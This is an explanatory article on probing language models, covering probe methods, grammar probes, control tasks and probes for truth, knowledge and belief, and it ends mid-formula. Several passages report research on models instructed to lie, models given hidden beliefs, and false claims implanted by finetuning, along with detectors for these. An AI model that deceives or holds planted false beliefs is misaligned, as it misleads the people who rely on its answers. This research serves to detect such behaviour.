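# Probing language models for truth, knowledge and hallucination

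## What a probe is and what probes found about language

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal state of a language model to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a verb is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, the model's internal state contains information about that label in a form that a simple classifier can use.

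Researchers in natural language processing developed probing to study grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, places the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when probing studies found many kinds of linguistic information inside neural networks. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained probes for epistemic properties, which concern truth, evidence or knowledge. The disputes about what a successful probe proves began with grammar, where the right answers are comparatively easy to check.

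### Hidden states and the training of a probe

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. BERT-base, a 2018 model that many probing studies use, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 hidden states.

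The vectors that enter the first layer carry no information about neighbouring words. The layers add this information. The word "run" has the same vocabulary entry in "a long run" and "they run", but its hidden states in the two phrases differ. In a model such as GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The last layer's hidden state at each position determines the model's prediction for the next token (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022, *Probing via Prompting*). Researchers who want one vector for a whole sentence from such a model therefore often take the hidden state at the final token, because only that state can depend on the whole sentence.

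Suppose that the label of interest is the tense of a sentence's main verb. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect sentences with labels, say 1 for past and 0 for present, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Run the frozen model on every sentence and store one hidden state per sentence, always from the same layer and the same token position.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the stored vectors of the training sentences.
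4. Apply the fitted classifier to the test sentences and compare its predictions with their labels.
5. Repeat the last three steps for each layer, which shows where in the network the label is easiest to predict.

Logistic regression turns a hidden state *h* into a probability:

p(past) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Fitting means choosing the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels of the training sentences the highest probability. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the prediction depends only on how far a hidden state lies along that direction. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has one or more layers of nonlinear units between the hidden state and the output, so it can find patterns that no single direction captures. A researcher who wants to report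 only the language model's best layer should choose it on a separate validation set, because the best of twelve test scores tends to overstate how well the probe performs.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, requires a cut-off, which is the probability above which the answer counts as "past". Many studies of truth and hallucination avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if two past-tense sentences (the positives) score 0.9 and 0.4, and two present-tense sentences (the negatives) score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect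 ranking gives 1. The same probe has an accuracy of 50% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 75% with a cut-off of 0.3. Even when the AUROC is high, using the probe to classify sentences still requires finding a cut-off that works in practice.

### Morphology, syntax and meaning

Morphology concerns the forms of words, including the endings that mark tense and number. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks for probing whole sentences. Three involve morphology, because the probe must predict the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, or whether the object is. They classed all three as semantic, though they acknowledged that the boundary with syntax is somewhat arbitrary. They studied sentence encoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector, and gave each task 100,000 training sentences and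 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books. No target verb or noun form appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "lied" is a past tense.

With an encoder trained to translate English into French, the probe reached 89.5% on tense, 90.3% on subject number and 89.1% on object number, where guessing gives 50%. A cruder representation, the average of the word vectors in each sentence, still gave 89.1%, 82.1% and 79.8%. Word vectors already reflect tense, and in 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Most of the success on tense therefore did not require identifying the main verb.

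The labels came from the Stanford Parser, a program that analyses grammar automatically. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task by hand and found that the parser was right on 85% of the tense labels, 88% of the subject-number labels and 86.5% of the object-number labels. A probe that scores well above those figures must be matching some of the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues drew this conclusion about an encoder they had trained to reproduce the parser's trees. The probe reached 95.1% on both number tasks with that encoder.

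Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. Linguists draw this structure as a parse tree, and the distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "Mary pushed John", both names attach to the verb, so each name is one link from "pushed" and two links from the other name. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states reproduce these distances. Their probe learns a matrix *B* such that, for any two words *i* and *j* in a sentence,

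‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the parse tree

The left-hand side is the squared straight-line distance between the two hidden states after a linear transformation. A separate transformation matches the squared length of a word's transformed vector to that word's depth in the tree. The labels for these probes come from a treebank, a corpus that pairs sentences with their parse trees. Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers, but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the two models' hidden states, a stronger claim than that a probe can recover one label per word.

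The broadest early study of meaning is *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). Its method, edge probing, has a probe predict a label for one or two spans of text. In "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "pushed" and "Mary", and the label the role of the one who pushes. The probe receives only the hidden states inside the spans, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has encoded it in those states. For five of the eight kinds of task, including semantic roles and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the labels came from OntoNotes 5.0, a large annotated corpus. The rest came from other annotated datasets.

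To measure what context adds, Tenney and colleagues also trained each probe on word vectors that carry no context and used the results as a baseline. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. For ELMo, context raised F1 on grammatical dependencies from 80.4 to 93.9, and on core semantic roles (who did what to whom) from 73.6 to 92.6. The gain was smaller, from 75.4 to 84.1, for roles such as purpose and cause, which follow syntax less closely than core roles do. On finer attributes, such as whether the person pushing is aware of doing so, context added 4.7 points on one dataset and 1.0 on another. On a set of pronoun puzzles that grammar alone cannot resolve, ELMo scored 53.5 against a baseline of 54.3. BERT-large, the best model in the study, scored 61.4, plus or minus about six points.

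Context added 22 points for ELMo on classifying the relation between two things, such as cause and effect, which seems to break this pattern. However, when the researchers gave the baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of that gain, because a word like "caused" tends to reveal the relation. The probe's success is therefore little evidence that ELMo represents causal relations.

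### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the model has learned. An experiment by Li and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a copy of GPT-2 after resetting its weights at random, removing anything the network had learned about English. A logistic regression probe was right 38.8% of the time and an MLP probe 47.9%, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag.

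Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring the problem with control tasks. A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but its labels are arbitrary. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task. The probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag, so its accuracy indicates how much it can learn by memorisation. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

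Their experiments used the first layer of ELMo and the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in points. In dependency prediction, the probe predicts which word each word attaches to in the parse tree. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
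|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large MLP is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but more than 21 points less selective. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units restores much of the lost selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. The dependency results support simple probes less strongly. The MLP is three points more accurate there, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

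Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing a word makes its part of speech much easier to guess.

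Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole preference for simple probes. If probing is meant to measure how much information the hidden states *R* hold about a label *T*, they argued, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. No one can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but the average error of any probe, measured as cross-entropy, puts an upper limit on it. A better probe gives a tighter limit. It follows that one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and that the contrast between learning the task and extracting the information is a false one.

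The second step of their argument is that a model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences ever produce the same hidden states, which is a mild assumption given vectors of hundreds of real numbers, they cannot contain less either. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and no experiment is needed to establish this. On this view, a probe can usefully study only how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues admitted that they had no rigorous definition of ease.

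They also criticised control tasks for giving "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb, and for penalising memorisation, which seems odd when learning words is largely memorisation. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in eleven languages. Knowing the fastText vector of an English word reduced the uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and knowing the BERT hidden state reduced it to 0.23. BERT showed no advantage in six of the eleven languages. Since the theory rules out a true disadvantage, the negative results must reflect imperfect probes and limited data, which again suggests that ease of extraction is what matters.

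Another difficulty is that accuracy on the control task can depend on the language model as well as the probe, even though the control labels are arbitrary. Li and colleagues found that a logistic regression reached 48.8% on their control task with the trained GPT-2 and only 35.8% with the randomised one. Selectivity also varies with the set-up. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reported a selectivity of 33 points (96% against 63%) with a two-layer probe on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, but used 17 tags and stopped the control training after a fixed number of steps. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes within one study.

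The two positions are closer than they sound. The information-theoretic argument shows that "the hidden states contain the property" is too weak a claim to be worth testing. Most researchers who use probes want to make a stronger claim, that the model has organised the property so that a simple function can recover it. A linear probe is a sensible way to test that claim, provided that the researcher reports how the same probe performs with arbitrary labels, with an untrained network and with the words alone.

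### Decodable and used

A model may not use a property even when a probe can easily decode it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset for this task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left nearly 70,000 training pairs. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help to choose the answer. They trained one set of models on the subset and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both sets for tense, using test sentences of the kind that Conneau and colleagues had built.

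The probes did about equally well in both cases. For an encoder that averages its hidden states over the sentence, accuracy on tense was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had not. Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, replacing these vectors with random ones cut the same encoder's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. Models that started from random vectors also showed no real difference between the two kinds of training data.

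An artificial task gave clearer evidence. The researchers trained models to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" from the hidden states well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Models with smaller hidden states retained less of this irrelevant information. The experiments used small networks rather than transformers such as BERT, but they show that a model does not necessarily rely on information that a probe can decode from it.

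To support a claim that a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Elazar and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2021, called amnesic probing, which Starace and colleagues describe briefly. It removes the property from the hidden states and measures how much the model's performance on a task drops. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes from every hidden state the component that the classifier uses, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer detect the property. If performance then drops, the property, or something closely linked to it, mattered for the task.

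The qualification matters because properties overlap. Starace and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of auxiliary verbs ("has", "will") from the hidden states of ordinary verbs in RoBERTa, and their probe's accuracy on ordinary verbs fell by 53% in relative terms. Subtracting random vectors made little difference. They measured the effect on a probe, not on RoBERTa's own predictions. Still, the result shows that deleting one category can damage another, so a drop in performance after a deletion does not by itself identify which property the model was using.

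In 2022 and 2023, researchers extended probing from grammar to truth. Language models had begun to answer factual questions in fluent prose, but some of the answers were false. A classifier that could detect false answers from the hidden states would have a practical value that a part-of-speech probe never had. The first truth probes used the same procedure as grammar probes but replaced labels such as "past" and "present" with "true" and "false". They were open to the same objections. A truth probe may rely on telltale words, so later studies compare it with a prompt baseline, a classifier that sees only the question's text. It may also decode a distinction that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Labeling posed a new problem, because an annotator can determine a verb's tense from the sentence alone but needs outside facts to determine whether a city is in a given country.

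## How labels for truth and knowledge differ from labels for grammar

A part-of-speech label depends on the text and an annotation convention. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the word "is" counts as an auxiliary under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation standard. Whether the sentence is true also depends on facts about Australia, and whether a particular model believes it depends on the model.

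Annotators do disagree about grammar. In *Annotating Norwegian Language Varieties on Twitter for Part-of-Speech* (2022), people who tagged the same tweets had an agreement of 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator often tagged the Norwegian verb for "to be" as an ordinary verb, contrary to the guidelines. Other cases are debatable even for people who know the rules. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives the example of "social" in "social media", which could be a noun or an adjective.

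Annotators can usually settle such cases by discussing the text and the convention. In *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, the human analyses of a test corpus were about 99.3% identical at first. After the annotators corrected errors and negotiated, a statistical test ruled out a disagreement rate as high as 0.1%. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output.

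Annotators tend to agree less as labels get closer to meaning. In *GiesKaNe* (2025), a grammatically annotated corpus, annotators reached an alpha of 0.958 on parts of speech, where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreed less on labels such as the semantic role of a phrase. Truth labels raise a different difficulty, because annotators cannot work out what the capital of Australia is by discussing a sentence about it.

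### Five properties and one example

Studies of truth and hallucination use labels for at least five epistemic properties, which an invented example can help separate. A researcher has the statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and a travel brochure that makes the same claim. She asks a language model ten times what the capital of Australia is, without showing it the brochure. It answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice.

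| Property | What the label depends on | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Text, world | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false |
| Correctness of an own answer | Question, answer, world | "Canberra" is correct, "Sydney" is incorrect |
| Knownness | Question, model | Known, if eight correct answers out of ten are enough |
| Faithfulness | Answer, source | "Canberra" contradicts the brochure, "Sydney" agrees with it |
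| Belief | The model's own stance | Probably that Canberra is the capital |

The label "known" or "unknown" applies to the question, so all ten answers share it. Researchers define these labels differently, and a definition that requires all ten answers to be correct would make this fact unknown. The label also depends on facts about the world, since someone has to judge which answers are correct, but two models can receive different labels for the same question.

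The researcher leaves the brochure out of the prompt because it could change the answers. How much it would change them depends on the model and the wording. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared 16 models on questions that included someone's stated belief, and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to follow the context less than smaller and base models.

The labels conflict most clearly on the two "Sydney" answers, which are incorrect but faithful to the brochure, even though the model arguably knows the right answer. A probe for factual errors would learn to flag the same hidden states that a probe for unsupported claims would learn to pass. The two probes would also learn opposite labels for "Canberra".

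If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the statement that Sydney is the capital would become true and the answer "Canberra" would become incorrect. The faithfulness labels, the model's stance and every part-of-speech tag would stay the same. But in many ordinary cases the five labels agree. "The capital of France is Paris" is true, a good encyclopaedia supports it, and most models know it, answer correctly and presumably believe it. A probe trained only on such statements and on obvious falsehoods could be detecting any of the five properties.

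Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, separated truth from the model's stance by finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as fact, mixed with as many ordinary web documents. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claim and to the fact it replaced.

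For most kinds of claim, the probe classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic science or history, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probe misclassified the implanted claims about cakes if it is meant to detect truth, but it may well have classified them correctly if it is meant to detect the model's stance.

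### How researchers label a stance

No reference work lists what a model believes, so researchers infer this from its behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. By this definition, answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is a lie if the model is following an instruction to deceive, but only a mistake if the answer turns up by chance in two samples out of ten.

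In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a judge model (a language model that labels another model's answers) receives descriptions of the real world and of a world in which a false claim holds, without being told which is which. It labels each answer as fitting one of the two worlds or as ambiguous. A model that answers as if a false claim were true without believing it could therefore get the same label as a model that does believe it.

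The way researchers verify a belief can also favour one detector over another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney attributes part of that success to the verification, which favoured beliefs readable in the chain of thought.

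Eight correct samples out of ten do not amount to a degree of belief of 0.8, because raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more frequent, might turn eight into six without changing the model's weights. A belief label must also specify whose belief it describes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), probes on parts of Mistral-7B predicted a story protagonist's beliefs with more than 75% accuracy. A model could encode that a brochure's author thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia while its own stance is that the capital is Canberra.

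### From an accurate probe to "the model knows"

Suppose that a probe separates true from false statements about capitals with 95% accuracy. To conclude that the model knows which statements are true, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The labels mark the intended property.
2. No correlated feature explains the result.
3. The signal holds beyond the training data.
4. The model uses the signal.

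The first premise fails if many labels do not fit the model under study. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau has no basis for classifying it as true or false. They therefore propose three categories. A statement φ is true for the model if the model's internal knowledge *K* gives it enough support, P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, and false if its negation has enough support, P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ. If neither probability reaches its threshold, the statement is "neither".

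Researchers rarely know what was in a model's training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names to write statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with confidence, although the method allowed them to abstain. A probe trained on true, false and invented statements did much better, but it may have learned partly to recognise strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

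A mismatch between the labels and the model also makes a probe's errors hard to interpret. If the probe's output differs from 5% of the labels, the probe may have misread the model in those cases, or it may have read the model correctly and the model is wrong.

Another feature that predicts the labels equally well would refute the second premise. For parts of speech, the obvious alternative is the word itself, and researchers can measure its contribution. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a hidden state adds to prediction beyond what the context-free word vector provides. With this correction, parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

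Truth labels coincide with more properties that a probe could detect instead than grammar labels do, and those properties are harder to measure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that usable datasets consist of settled, unambiguous facts. In such datasets, the statements labeled true are also the ones that are true and easy to verify online, true and widely believed in the West, and accepted by scientists. A dataset may also create false statements by inserting random cities, as in "The capital of Australia is Lima", which is both false and unlikely to appear in text. "Sydney" makes a better test because it is false but often appears near "Australia". If the model reliably answers "Canberra" but the probe still scores the Sydney statement as true, the probe is probably responding to plausibility.

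The same concern applies to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. Comparing probes directly can rule out some alternative explanations of what they track. The study also trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed from claims the study classed as false for that era. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the two probes were not picking up the same property.

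The third premise fails if accuracy falls towards chance on new subjects, wordings or settings, as Levinstein and Herrmann found when they added negated statements. Probes may transfer across some of these changes but not others. The truth probes in the role-playing study were trained on plain text but still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes trained only on true and false statements transferred poorly between cities, medicines and word definitions. Poor transfer refutes the claim that the probe has found a general signal, though the model may still encode truth in the new domain in some other way.

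As with grammar, testing the fourth premise requires an intervention on the hidden states. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements off before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the last hidden state forwards and backwards along a probe's truth direction and recorded how the log-probability of "Latvia" changed. They did the same with a random sequence of tokens of the same length. If a shift changes both log-probabilities equally, it has no effect specific to truth, which would refute the premise for that direction.

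At the strongest setting, the extra effect on the correct word was 0.439 standard deviations for the study's own probe and 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between the average true and the average false hidden state. A 2024 design that allows for negated statements had almost as large an effect as the study's probe, at 0.411, although it had transferred poorly to other subjects. The model's output can therefore depend on a direction that does not work as a general truth detector, so evidence for the fourth premise cannot replace evidence for the third.

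### When a signal counts as a belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for hidden states to represent a grammatical property. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the states to misrepresent the property. The last condition allows representations to explain mistakes. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

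Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's criteria of information and use, while coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in grammar. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if their truth helps explain why the model performs well. They compare decoding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones but rejected this because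 reasonableness is much harder to test.

This limits the test to settled questions, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied models' beliefs on subjective topics, so it could not apply the accuracy criterion and relied on coherence and consistency instead.

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs respect logic, or the rules of probability if they come in degrees. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should give 0.1 to its negation. The decoded belief should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and the method should also work on combinations of sentences. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they worked less well with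 "or" on several topics.

A researcher can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent set of labels marks exactly one of those two claims as true. Coherence alone is a weak criterion, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can be about as coherent as truth.

The coherence criterion is compatible with the "neither" category. For example, a model might give 0.5 to the statement about Staakess and 0.5 to its negation. These numbers obey the rules of probability, and if both thresholds are 0.8, the statement counts as neither true nor false for the model.

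Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds. If a model tracked truth differently for every topic, it might have beliefs in some sense, but a researcher could not decode them on a topic where she lacked the answers needed to train a new probe.

A model uses a representation only if it draws on it to produce its output. This is easy to check for grammar. If a researcher edits the hidden state of "People" from plural to singular, the model should give "is" a higher probability as the next word. The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict because honest answers and effective lies both depend on having the facts right. The same edit can therefore have opposite effects on what the model writes.

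In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. The criteria are matters of degree with no set threshold, so these results support calling the representations belief-like but don't settle whether they are beliefs.

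*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises the more serious objection that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur in many domains, have to fit together to some extent, and will usually be accurate on well-known facts. According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Probing experiments seldom vary the evidence or the stakes.

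An experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits this objection. They tried to implant false claims by finetuning and also through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model. The prompted model used the claims in its work, and the standard truth probe classed most of them as true for both models. But when the researchers told the models to examine their beliefs, or had another model argue against the claims, the prompted model often gave them up, while the finetuned model usually kept them. The prompted model behaved much as one would expect if it had merely accepted the claims, and the truth probe did not reveal this difference.

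A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, distinguished most of them from real facts but missed the most plausible ones that finetuning had implanted. Slocum and colleagues caution that even when the probe succeeds, the model may still believe the falsehood, because the probe could be detecting traces of the training process.

Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left open how a model's beliefs should change over time, so their criteria do not test for the stability that Friedman and Duede consider essential. One way to start testing for it is to follow a probe through a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readout moved with the answer the model kept. A belief would behave this way, but so would acceptance, and the experiment would have to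 vary the evidence and the stakes separately to tell them apart.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied behaviour without a probe. They inferred a single hidden variable from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because the standard method for people, paying them for accurate bets, does not work on a model. Smolin and Wilder's result weakens that doubt for capable models, but it does not identify which hidden states, if any, represent the belief.

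## The truth of a statement the model is given

To build the simplest truth probes, a researcher writes statements whose truth anyone can look up, gives them to the model, and trains a probe on its hidden states to separate the true statements from the false ones. Using supplied statements makes the experiment easy to control, because every model reads the same statements with the same labels, and the researcher can insert a single "not" and see how the probe's predictions change. However, a model's hidden states may look different when it reads someone else's false sentence than when it produces a false answer of its own.

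### The first truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained SAPLMA ("statement accuracy prediction based on language model activations"), a probe that later studies have often copied. Their statements covered six topics, including companies, chemical elements, animals, inventors and scientific facts. A typical false one is "Indium has the symbol As".

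The probe was an MLP with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later study of the method's limits, Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five passes over the data without tuning its settings. They trained separate probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b.

They trained each probe on five topics, measured its accuracy on the sixth, and repeated this with each of the other topics held out. A probe trained and tested only on chemical elements might succeed by learning patterns peculiar to elements, which would not help it with companies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reused the probe but pooled the topics and drew test statements at random, so the probe was tested on topics it had seen in training. The paper then applied the probe to transformed versions of the statements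 and concluded that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on deception by language models, reports that the original probe was 71% accurate. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true, with five worked examples in the prompt, gave 53% accuracy. According to the survey, this suggests that the hidden states contain information about falsity that the model does not fully use when it generates text. That may be right, but some of the 18-point difference may come from the extra labels, since the probe learned from labelled statements on five topics and the prompt contained only five examples.

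The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", also claims more than tests on supplied statements can support, because a model that reads a false statement is not lying. They did test statements that the models had generated, but labelling those as true or false raises separate problems.

*LUMOS* (2026) adapts this design to multiple-choice questions. It joins the question to each of the four options, scores the hidden state at the final token of each combination, and chooses the option with the highest score. This method needs no cut-off, since only the order of the four scores matters.

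### A difference between two averages

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements and a simpler probe. They considered some of the earlier statements confusing, so they wrote most of their own from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". They chose facts that the models would almost certainly know, because a probe could fail on an obscure fact if the model didn't know it. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

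To decide which hidden states to probe, they used patching. They gave the model a prompt with two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unmarked statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved the model's hidden states. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one hidden state with the corresponding one from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

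Replacing a hidden state had a large effect at three places in the 13-billion-parameter model. The first was the city's name, where the state probably encodes which city it is. The second was the end of the prompt, where the state already encodes the answer. The third was the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the states there store whether the statement is true, and they probed the hidden states at the full stop.

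The first analysis of these states used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the first two components separated true from false statements within each template dataset. So truth, or something that coincides with it, was one of the largest differences between the hidden states, though statements from a single template don't differ in many other ways.

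The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, so true statements of one kind lay where false statements of the other kind did. In the largest model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, and that a smaller model may encode something less abstract than truth, such as whether two terms are closely associated.

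Their probe is a direction computed from two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

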